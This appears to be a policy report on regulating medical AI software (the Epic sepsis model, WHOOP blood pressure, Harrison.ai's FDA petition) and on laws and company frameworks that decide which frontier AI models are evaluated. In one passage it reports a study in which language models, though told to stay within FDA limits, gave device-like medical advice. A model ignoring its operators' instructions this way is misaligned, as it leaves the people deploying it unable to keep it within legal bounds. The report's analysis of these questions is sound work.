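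WHOOP, a company that makes fitness wristbands, tested the boundary of FDA review with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After the user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff, it estimates their blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The FDA told WHOOP in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, that the company was selling an unauthorized device.

The FDA argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever disclaimers the company adds. It also argued that the feature was not low-risk. A person with high blood pressure who gets a falsely low reading may feel reassured and go untreated, and because the condition often has no symptoms, they may not discover the mistake until they have a stroke or heart attack. The FDA also had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor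 their hypertension.

WHOOP kept the feature running and replied that it was meant to show people how their bodies respond to training, sleep and stress. The company had trained its model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. It also said that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy.

In January 2026 the FDA dropped the first argument. A wristband may now show blood pressure as a wellness feature if it is non-invasive, its maker makes no medical claims, it does not prompt users to take specific clinical action, and someone has validated any clinical-looking figures. The maker's own testing can be enough for this. By late June the agency had closed the WHOOP case, citing both the new policy and the company's changes to the feature and its labelling. SGB Media's *Whoop gets a win for BPI feature* prints the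 agency's letter, which covers only the modified version.

The first argument was probably too broad. By the same reasoning, a bathroom scale might be a medical device, because weight is associated with obesity. The second argument is harder to dismiss, because a falsely low reading from a device labeled "wellness" misleads the user just as much. Validation should make such readings rarer, but under this policy the FDA does not plan to look at the validation data.

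Under these conditions, a wellness product may tell a user that seeing a professional could help, but it may not call a reading abnormal, name a medical condition or cite a clinical threshold. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure therefore gets a vaguer warning than a regulated monitor could give. Danzis and Dworkin point out a similar tension for companies, which might have to validate their figures but are not allowed to advertise them as clinically accurate.

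### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, apparently without FDA review. At the time, the FDA had published only a first draft of its policy on decision support. The FDA now counts sepsis alarms as devices, so the model probably spread more because nobody had settled whether such software was a device than because Congress meant to exclude it.

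In practice the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Its accuracy was also lower when researchers used only earlier data. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion. A developer could easily miss this, because the model looks accurate when tested on complete hospital records but fails when a warning would be useful.

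Hospitals found other problems. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Covid-19 had just changed who was in the hospital, which may have made the model less accurate, although even accurate alerts can overwhelm a busy ward. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that in two county emergency departments, the alerts caught too few cases to be useful and were about as good as random alerts at ruling sepsis out.

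Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original statistical model with a more flexible one, addressed earlier criticisms of its methods, and let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients.

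The new version did better on every measure at every site. When the researchers set each model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one. That is still roughly three to seven false alarms for each real case. Counting every score separately instead of every patient makes the ratio look worse, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alarms for each true one this way.

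The 60% figure is also somewhat generous. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these exclusions removed 30% of sepsis cases. If we count those cases as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. That count may be too harsh, since nobody can predict sepsis in a patient who arrives with it.

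The most important result for a regulator may be how much the hospitals differed. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have needed to send an alert at a score of 14, while MetroHealth in Cleveland could have waited until 35. If a reviewer had approved the model on MetroHealth's data with a cutoff of 35, Michigan would have missed many more patients. A single review before sale could have exposed the problem with antibiotic orders, but it could not have shown how well the model would work at each hospital. FDA officials seem to have accepted this. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) recommends making repeated local monitoring central to the development of health AI.

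These studies measured the first version's accuracy, not how many patients it harmed, and doctors may have recognized many of the cases it missed. Another sepsis tool, TREWS, which Johns Hopkins designed with help from nurses and intensive care doctors, was associated with fewer sepsis deaths in a prospective study at several hospitals. A long review that kept such a tool out of hospitals could also have harmed patients.

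In August 2025, three years after Epic released the replacement, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original model. If the FDA had regulated it from the start, Epic would have had to report serious malfunctions, and the agency could have pressed for a recall. Instead, each hospital had to find the published studies or run its own tests.

### Chatbots and the limits of intended use

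The US rules depend on what a company intends its product to do, so they are hard to apply to a general-purpose language model that will discuss almost anything. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's conditions for unregulated decision support. Both still readily gave the kind of advice a regulated device would give, across a range of scenarios.

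Those models are now more than two years old, and current ones may follow such instructions better. A model can also break the FDA's conditions while giving good advice. The conditions favor a tool that offers options to a doctor who has time to think, but a person at home with crushing chest pain needs a single instruction to call an ambulance. The experiment shows that instructing the model was not enough to keep it inside a legal category, but not whether patients would have been better or worse off if the instruction had worked.

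According to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, 72% of physicians reported using AI in their practice in 2026, much of it through consumer products that nobody had validated as medical devices.

Officially, the FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device. In January 2026 its then commissioner, Marty Makary, took a more relaxed view of products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said in remarks that Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reprinted. He did not want to shut a product down over one inaccurate result, though he said the agency should guard against major safety concerns. Neither of that month's guidance documents dealt directly with medical chatbots.

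The FDA (2026) took up the subject in August, with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposed to judge their risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes it. A chatbot that explains a cholesterol result would presumably rank low on both scales, and a system that orders drugs for a hospital patient would rank high on both. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea but wants the FDA to leave out software that is not legally a device. The agency received hundreds of comments and had yet to write a policy in November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

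A graded scale like this would suit chatbots better than the 2016 exclusions, which classify software as either a device or not. But someone would still have to predict how people will use a product. A patient may use a general explanation to decide whether to see a doctor, and a wrong answer then does more harm than the product's stated purpose suggests.

### Europe moved the other way

While the United States was taking software out of device law, the European Union was tightening its rules for devices. Under the EU's older rules, makers of the lowest class of device and of most diagnostic tests could certify their own products. Two regulations adopted in 2017 moved much medical software and most tests into classes that an independent organisation has to assess, because a wrong result can lead to the wrong treatment.

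The EU has repeatedly postponed its deadlines for this change, partly because there were too few qualified assessors. In 2023 it gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2028, and in 2024 it gave makers of some tests until the end of 2029. Meanwhile, makers that met certain conditions could keep selling products they had certified themselves.

The two systems can now treat the same product very differently. The EU puts software that suggests treatments for individual patients in at least a moderate risk class, while in the US it may not be a device at all, as *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* explains. A program that matches cancer patients to drugs from a published guideline could need an outside assessment in Germany and nothing in Ohio. (The EU's AI Act also relies on these device classes.)

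However, stricter law has not kept unreviewed software away from European patients. The same article reports that companies were probably breaking the law by offering chatbots on the EU market that claim to give patients medical advice. People there can ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their symptoms, though none of the three carries the CE mark that a medical device needs in the EU. For general-purpose chatbots, the two systems may differ less in practice than in law.

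### How much did review add?

For comparison, nearly all the AI software that did go through the FDA took the 510(k) route, which does not require a company to test a product prospectively on patients. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Of these, 218 (24%) had no clinical performance study, and the public documents for another 180 (20%) did not make clear whether there had been one. Evidence that a device improves patients' health is much rarer. One 2026 article gives its count in the title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

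So a 510(k) review might not have stopped the first Epic model. A reviewer who asked how accurately it predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it would have seen the problem. But the FDA has cleared many AI products without any clinical study, and a reviewer who saw only the 87% figure might have been satisfied.

Recalls give some idea of what review missed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 cleared AI devices (6.3%), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Faults that appear so soon were probably present during review.

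Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This suggests that the FDA could prevent some recalls by demanding more evidence, but the link may be weaker than it looks. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for that difference. After adjusting for it, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology product with hardware had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The ranges around those two estimates overlap almost completely.

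Publicly traded companies made about half of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The analysis did not adjust for sales, so the difference could also arise because these companies' products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

Nobody can say whether medical software that escaped review fails more often than reviewed software. The natural benchmark is the 2.1% recall rate for stand-alone software, but excluded software has no matching figure because a company that fixes a fault in it has no duty to tell the FDA.

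## What did the FDA say when an AI company asked for an exemption?

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software helps radiologists read scans, petitioned the FDA to let experienced makers of such software add products without filing new 510(k)s. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026, in a 16-page letter that answered the company point by point. The failed 2021 proposal had also covered radiology software, but was supported by little more than a count of reports. Harrison.ai made a detailed argument, so the FDA had to explain what its reviewers add.

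### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered four types of software, which the FDA listed in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). A company could skip the 510(k) only if it already held a relevant clearance:

| Type of software | What it does | Clearance the company must already hold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places on a scan that may be abnormal | Any of the first three types |
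| Diagnosis | Scores a suspicious spot that the radiologist has picked out | Any of the first three types |
| Detection and diagnosis | Does both | Any of the first three types |
| Triage | Flags urgent scans so that someone reads them sooner | Triage |

The company would also have to monitor each exempt product in use, let hospitals export its results, and sell only to sites that train their users. The products would stay in class II, and the special controls, registration and injury reporting would still apply. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the affected product codes made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

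The requested exemption would have depended on who made the product, whereas the exemption for bedpans covers any manufacturer. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition argued that the FDA already had the authority to grant such an exemption and cited a partial exemption from 2018. That was probably the one for genetic risk tests, which also let a company add products after a single review.

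Harrison.ai filed its petition on October 22, so it would have been granted by default after 180 days, around April 20, if the FDA had not responded. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and physicists, expected a decision in late April because it counted 120 days from the FDA's notice. By then the exemption would already have taken effect.

Some observers thought the FDA might grant the exemption. *An AI startup floats FDA deregulation, using an obscure backdoor* (Aguilar, 2026) reported that the agency's leaders had promised deregulation and that the new head of its digital health centre had been a senior executive at a Harrison.ai subsidiary. The refusal is therefore hard to attribute to hostility toward AI companies.

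### The case on access and cost

Radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than a hundred findings at once. In the United States, Harrison.ai's nine clearances cover only 13 uses, on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company's reply to the refusal, argues that this difference harms patients. An X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may wait a long time for a radiologist, and software that checked for the full range of findings might catch a lung cancer while it is still treatable. The company also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033.

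It says companies cut down their products for the US market mainly because of the evidence that the FDA demands. Companies often have to run studies in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. If every finding needs that kind of evidence, a product with a hundred findings becomes very expensive.

The complaint about cost is plausible, and the American College of Radiology partly agrees with it. The college says the FDA could rely on tests of the software alone if only people qualified to read scans unaided can use it. The claim about patients is weaker. Having more AI findings available in London does not show that Londoners are healthier as a result, and low use in the United States could have causes other than the FDA. For example, the college notes that US practices get no dedicated payment for checking and monitoring AI tools.

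Two other makers, Lunit and Quibim, supported the petition. Lunit said that repeating the 510(k) for every minor update or new type of lesion adds cost with diminishing returns for safety, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. It also liked that the exemption would keep out "unproven manufacturers." But a newcomer with better software would have had to pay for a full review while its established rivals skipped theirs. This would have favoured incumbents, although HHS had wanted the 2021 exemptions partly to help new firms enter the market.

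Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. One opponent, RevealDx, makes imaging software and had just received an FDA clearance, so it might have qualified for the exemption. It argued that nobody has yet established how well monitoring after sale works for these products.

### How the FDA answered

Harrison.ai pointed out that people had reported few adverse events involving this software. The FDA replied that false positives and similar failures are not recorded as adverse events, and that its own review may have kept reports and recalls down (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). The American College of Radiology said adverse event reports are scarce because a radiologist who disagrees with the software writes their own conclusion in the patient's report and moves on.

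The point about false positives is strong. The claim about review needs evidence that reviewers were catching problems, and the FDA offered some. Staff looked at the 510(k)s they had cleared under one product code over several years and found that they had put every one on hold before clearing it. In each case the reasons included problems with how the company had tested the software's performance, or with the results. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that many of these companies already had an authorization for similar software.

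Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, that if every applicant falls short, including the experienced ones, the FDA may expect the wrong things. The figure can't settle this, because a check that stops every product doesn't show which ones were dangerous. All of these products were eventually cleared, so it would help to know what changed during the holds. A company that fixed its software or dropped an unsupported claim benefited from review, while one that only rewrote its statistics may not have. It would be useful to know how often companies remove findings from a product in response to feedback, but Harrison.ai says the FDA does not systematically track this.

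The two sides also disagreed about how much one clearance proves. Harrison.ai's argument was, in short, that a company which had met the requirements once could be trusted to meet them again. The FDA answered that a 510(k) compares one device with one predicate, and that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind even the cleared device. (The company might have bought the product from someone else, for example.)

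The skills also don't carry over easily. For each new use, a company has to collect representative scans, decide what counts as the right answer, and understand how doctors will act on the output. Software that finds suspicious spots needs different tests from software that scores a spot the radiologist has already found, but the petition would have let a company with clearance for one skip clearance for the other. An imaging company that moves from mammograms to brain scans has to redo much more of the work than a genetic testing company that adds a variant.

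The petition argued that the software met the factor about detectable changes because changes are "readily detected by users, licensed radiologists," who look at the scans themselves or run routine tests. The FDA disagreed because the radiologist may not learn the patient's true condition until after a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, often only a biopsy can show whether the software has flagged a cancer or a harmless spot.

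Routine testing is the stronger part of Harrison.ai's argument. A hospital could regularly run the software on old scans with known diagnoses and would probably notice a general decline in accuracy. But the American College of Radiology expects that most practices, especially small ones, will rely on the manufacturer's assurances because they lack the resources to test the software themselves.

Several commenters worried that the technology in exempt products could differ greatly from what the FDA had cleared. The RSNA (2026), a society of radiologists and imaging professionals, pointed out that the petition would exempt new products as well as modest updates. A company could get a clearance for a narrow image classifier and then rely on that clearance to sell a product built on a general-purpose model. The usual limits on exemption might still apply, but the company would be the first to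 judge whether they did.

Harrison.ai proposed monitoring after sale as the main substitute for review. The FDA objected that, under the petition, it would have no way to assess each company's monitoring plan, so companies would decide for themselves what their products' risks required. The agency called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health." The FDA's own monitoring would have been a weak safeguard. According to STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026), congressional auditors reported in 2024 that the agency itself considered its surveillance mechanisms inadequate.

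In its refusal, the FDA said Harrison.ai had not provided evidence for one of its central claims, that good processes carry over from one product to the next. The agency did not find that unreviewed radiology software hurts patients. The decision also concerns narrow diagnostic tools that everyone agreed were medical devices. Mosaic Clinical Technologies later petitioned the FDA to ask when more general models that interpret both images and text count as devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*.

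### The radiologists' conditions

The American College of Radiology did not ask the FDA to reject the petition outright. It listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it in modified form, and several would have repaired specific weaknesses:

- **A closer match.** The earlier clearance would have to be for the same type of software, with similar technology and a related kind of scan. A clearance for chest X-rays would not unlock chest CT, but one for chest CT could unlock CT of the abdomen. This would stop companies from getting an easy clearance in order to skip review of something harder.
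- **Public information.** When the FDA clears a device it publishes a summary, which is the main public source on how the device performs. Exempt products would have none, so companies would have to publish a replacement, along with summaries of their monitoring plans and results.
- **An independent registry.** Companies could sell only to hospitals that send performance data to a national registry. The college runs one, so it has an interest here, but a registry would supply information that injury reports lack.
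- **Checks by the FDA.** The agency would verify that each company had chosen the right product code, audit its monitoring, and be ready to rescind the exemption quickly.

The college also wanted companies to file their test evidence with the FDA, so that staff could read it without starting an inspection. With all of this in place, a company would avoid the wait for clearance but probably still do most of the work. Hospitals would take on more work, and the college warned that nobody was offering to pay them for it.

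### Approving changes in advance

The FDA suggested that Harrison.ai could get some of what it wanted through a predetermined change control plan. A company submits this plan with its application for the original product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes the company expects to make, explain how the company will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorized the product with its plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission.

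Suppose a company has trained software to find collapsed lungs on images from two brands of X-ray machine. Its plan could say that it will retrain the software for a third brand, test it on a specified set of scans, and release the update only if it reaches a stated accuracy. If the company later wants the software to find pneumonia too, and the plan doesn't mention this, the company would probably have to go back to the FDA.

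FDA staff would have seen only the company's earlier product under the petition, but such a plan lets them object to a poor test before the company relies on it. Even with a plan, no reviewer checks the test results before the update goes out, so the FDA still depends on the company to follow the plan.

Harrison.ai replied that change plans do not solve its main problem, the evidence needed to get a product with many findings cleared. That seems right, since a plan makes later changes easier but not the first clearance. RSNA complained instead that the plans are voluntary and that companies use them inconsistently. It wants the FDA to make them mandatory. It also wants radiologists to be able to report problems directly to the agency, because a hospital may run several companies' tools at once and no single company sees how they interact.

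### Certifying companies instead of products

The FDA had once explored a more ambitious version of Harrison.ai's idea. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, and it later chose nine companies to take part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. FDA staff visited each company for two days to see how it worked, according to RAPS's *Companies reflect on first steps in digital health*.

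Under Pre-Cert, the FDA planned to appraise a company's practices first and then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale. If it did, the review would be shorter than usual, and the company would track the product's performance afterward. Pre-Cert would therefore have directly examined the kind of company practices that Harrison.ai later asked the FDA to infer from a single clearance.

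To test this, staff replaced some of the usual software documents in old applications with a summary of the company's appraisal. They concluded that reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company was certified or a detailed report they could examine. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen the appraisals.

The pilot ended in September 2022, mostly for legal reasons, which the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains. An agency needs White House approval to collect the same information from ten or more participants, so the FDA had stopped at nine. It could formally use the new approach only on De Novo requests, which companies file for new kinds of device with no predicate, and few suitable products came up. Any special controls it wrote for a pilot product would also have applied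 to every later equivalent, including those from companies it had never appraised. It also could not require more information than existing law did, so it relied on what the companies volunteered, which was hard to compare.

The FDA concluded that the approach was "not practical" under current law and that a new approach would need legislation. The pilot covered too few products to show whether software from certified companies is safe enough to need less review. Silverman, who used to run the FDA's device compliance office, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves another try with more support from Congress.

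## Which AI systems do current rules excuse from evaluation?

The FDA exempts named types of device, such as bedpans, but AI laws mostly excuse models based on how much computation was used to train them and how much money their developers make. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose the tests. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027, and three proposals in Congress would add testing by outsiders.

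### Estimating training computation

A developer can estimate a model's training computation with a simple formula:

Training computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6.

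Here are four invented models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

| Parameters | Computation (FLOP) | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 × 10^22 | Below every line |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below the EU's line for evaluation (10^25) |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above the EU's line, below the US states' line (10^26) |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above both |

A developer can cross a compute threshold by training a model of the same size on more data. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens, for example, would take just over 10^25 floating-point operations.

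The formula is approximate. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their developers should count only those. The formula also leaves out some of the computation done after the main training run. California, New York and Illinois count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning too, so the 400-billion-parameter model would come under their laws if its developer used another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it.

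### The EU's line for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages. A model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* lists the duties of such a model's developer: keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties involves testing the model for dangerous abilities.

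The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with "systemic risk," its term for the danger from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities," and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to a summary titled *EU AI Act*.

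A model below the line still counts as having systemic risk if tests show that it has high impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model as equally capable, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the amended law. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model is above the line can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's capabilities show no systemic risk.

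So the EU's compute threshold is less absolute than an exemption for a device type. But the Commission can only designate a model if it has a reason to examine it, and the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model has no duty to run the tests that might give it that reason.

The Act also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

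### How applications avoid the high-risk tier

Other parts of the Act cover applications, meaning AI systems with a particular use. The provider of a "high-risk" application has to manage its risks, test it and assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it. The Act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, grading exams and credit scoring. Most applications fall outside this category because their use isn't on the list.

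As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act excuses an application on its high-risk list if it poses no significant risk because it only does a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicates from a pile of job applications, or improves work that a person has already finished. An application that profiles people can't use this exception. The provider decides whether its application qualifies and has to document that decision. Device makers likewise decide for themselves whether their products fall within the limits on exemption. The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

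The Act uses device law to decide which AI in medical devices is high-risk. The AI is high-risk only if an independent organisation has to assess the device. If the maker may certify the device itself, the high-risk duties don't apply to its AI features, however the underlying model was built.

The EU's AI Act does not yet require any high-risk application to be evaluated. The duties for listed uses would have begun on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards and guidelines companies needed were not ready.

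### California's two tiers

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company that has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer." If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

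A frontier developer below the revenue line must publish a report with each new frontier model, but the report need not include anything about safety testing. It must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and kinds of output, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The company must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without real human supervision, or a model that evades control.

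A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk and what it does if so. It must follow the framework, publish summaries of the assessments made under it, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

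SB 53 requires each large developer to do only the evaluations it has promised. The law does not prescribe a test or a passing score, and no official has to approve the developer's framework or model. If a company's framework says that minor updates need no new tests, the company can legally release a minor update without them.

A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million is therefore treated roughly like a company that makes exempt stethoscopes. A developer that has never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model is not covered at all, like the maker of a sleep app. The law also mostly excuses a large company's smaller models. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents with those models but does not require it.

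### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered more models. The New York State Senate's text of the original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some models made from them by distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. A distilled model can have much of the stronger model's ability even though training it takes far less computation.

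Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the law with California's, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million, and no longer mentions cost or distillation. A distilled model is therefore probably covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

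New York also excuses accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the programme's running costs. The section on civil penalties mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller one would face for failing to publish its report.

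Illinois draws the same lines and was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text from before the governor signed it, requires large developers to have a framework and hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

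The audit fills a gap that the law firm Akerman identified in California and New York, which have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. But the auditor examines the company's compliance and internal controls, and does not have to test a model. If the framework excuses a certain kind of model from testing, the auditor can confirm that the company applied the exemption correctly without judging whether the exemption is sound.

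### The proposals in Congress

No federal law yet defines which AI systems must be evaluated and which are exempt. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by three journalists (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), compares the main proposals as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

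The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The draft comes from two Democrats and a Republican, who had published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

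Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three bills to premarket approval for a pacemaker. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills leave the testing to independent organisations. How many models each of the three bills would excuse depends on how its final text defines an advanced or frontier model.

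The White House has already moved toward reviewing models without a statute. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in July 2026 it was close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating models before release, but that it was still unclear which models would count as frontier models and how voluntary the process would be. By December, Hashim and colleagues described Schiff's approval requirement as in effect formalizing the administration's approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

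### How developers choose what to test

The state laws rely on developers' own frameworks, so the triggers for evaluation in those frameworks matter as much as the thresholds in the laws themselves. Companies can change these triggers, though in California a large developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with a quick check of whether a new model needed a comprehensive assessment. A model could skip the assessment unless it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. "Notably more capable" meant reaching at least four times the "effective compute" in tests of risky abilities. Effective compute adjusts for better training methods, so a model trained with the same computation but a method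 twice as efficient would count as having twice the effective compute.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered every frontier model that the company planned to release, but it covered incremental updates and distilled models only if they showed an unexpectedly large increase in capability. This capability threshold works only if the company runs enough quick tests on each update to notice the increase.

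Both triggers compare a new model with an older one. The company does the comparison itself, and it usually prefers a particular result.

Whether a company considers a model "frontier" can determine whether it publishes a safety report. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with a major model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, explained that the model was no more intelligent than o3, which did have a system card, and offered no new ways of interacting. OpenAI also published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a web page.

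The comparison with o3 was a sensible reason to worry less about dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to skip the report, because a less intelligent model can still be easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. OpenAI made the decision under its own policy, when no US law required such a report. Today SB 53 would require a report with risk assessments if the model's training had used more than 10^26 operations, whether or not OpenAI considered it a frontier model.

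### Exemption by comparison

The EU included this kind of comparison in its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one whose risks the developer has fully assessed and found acceptable.

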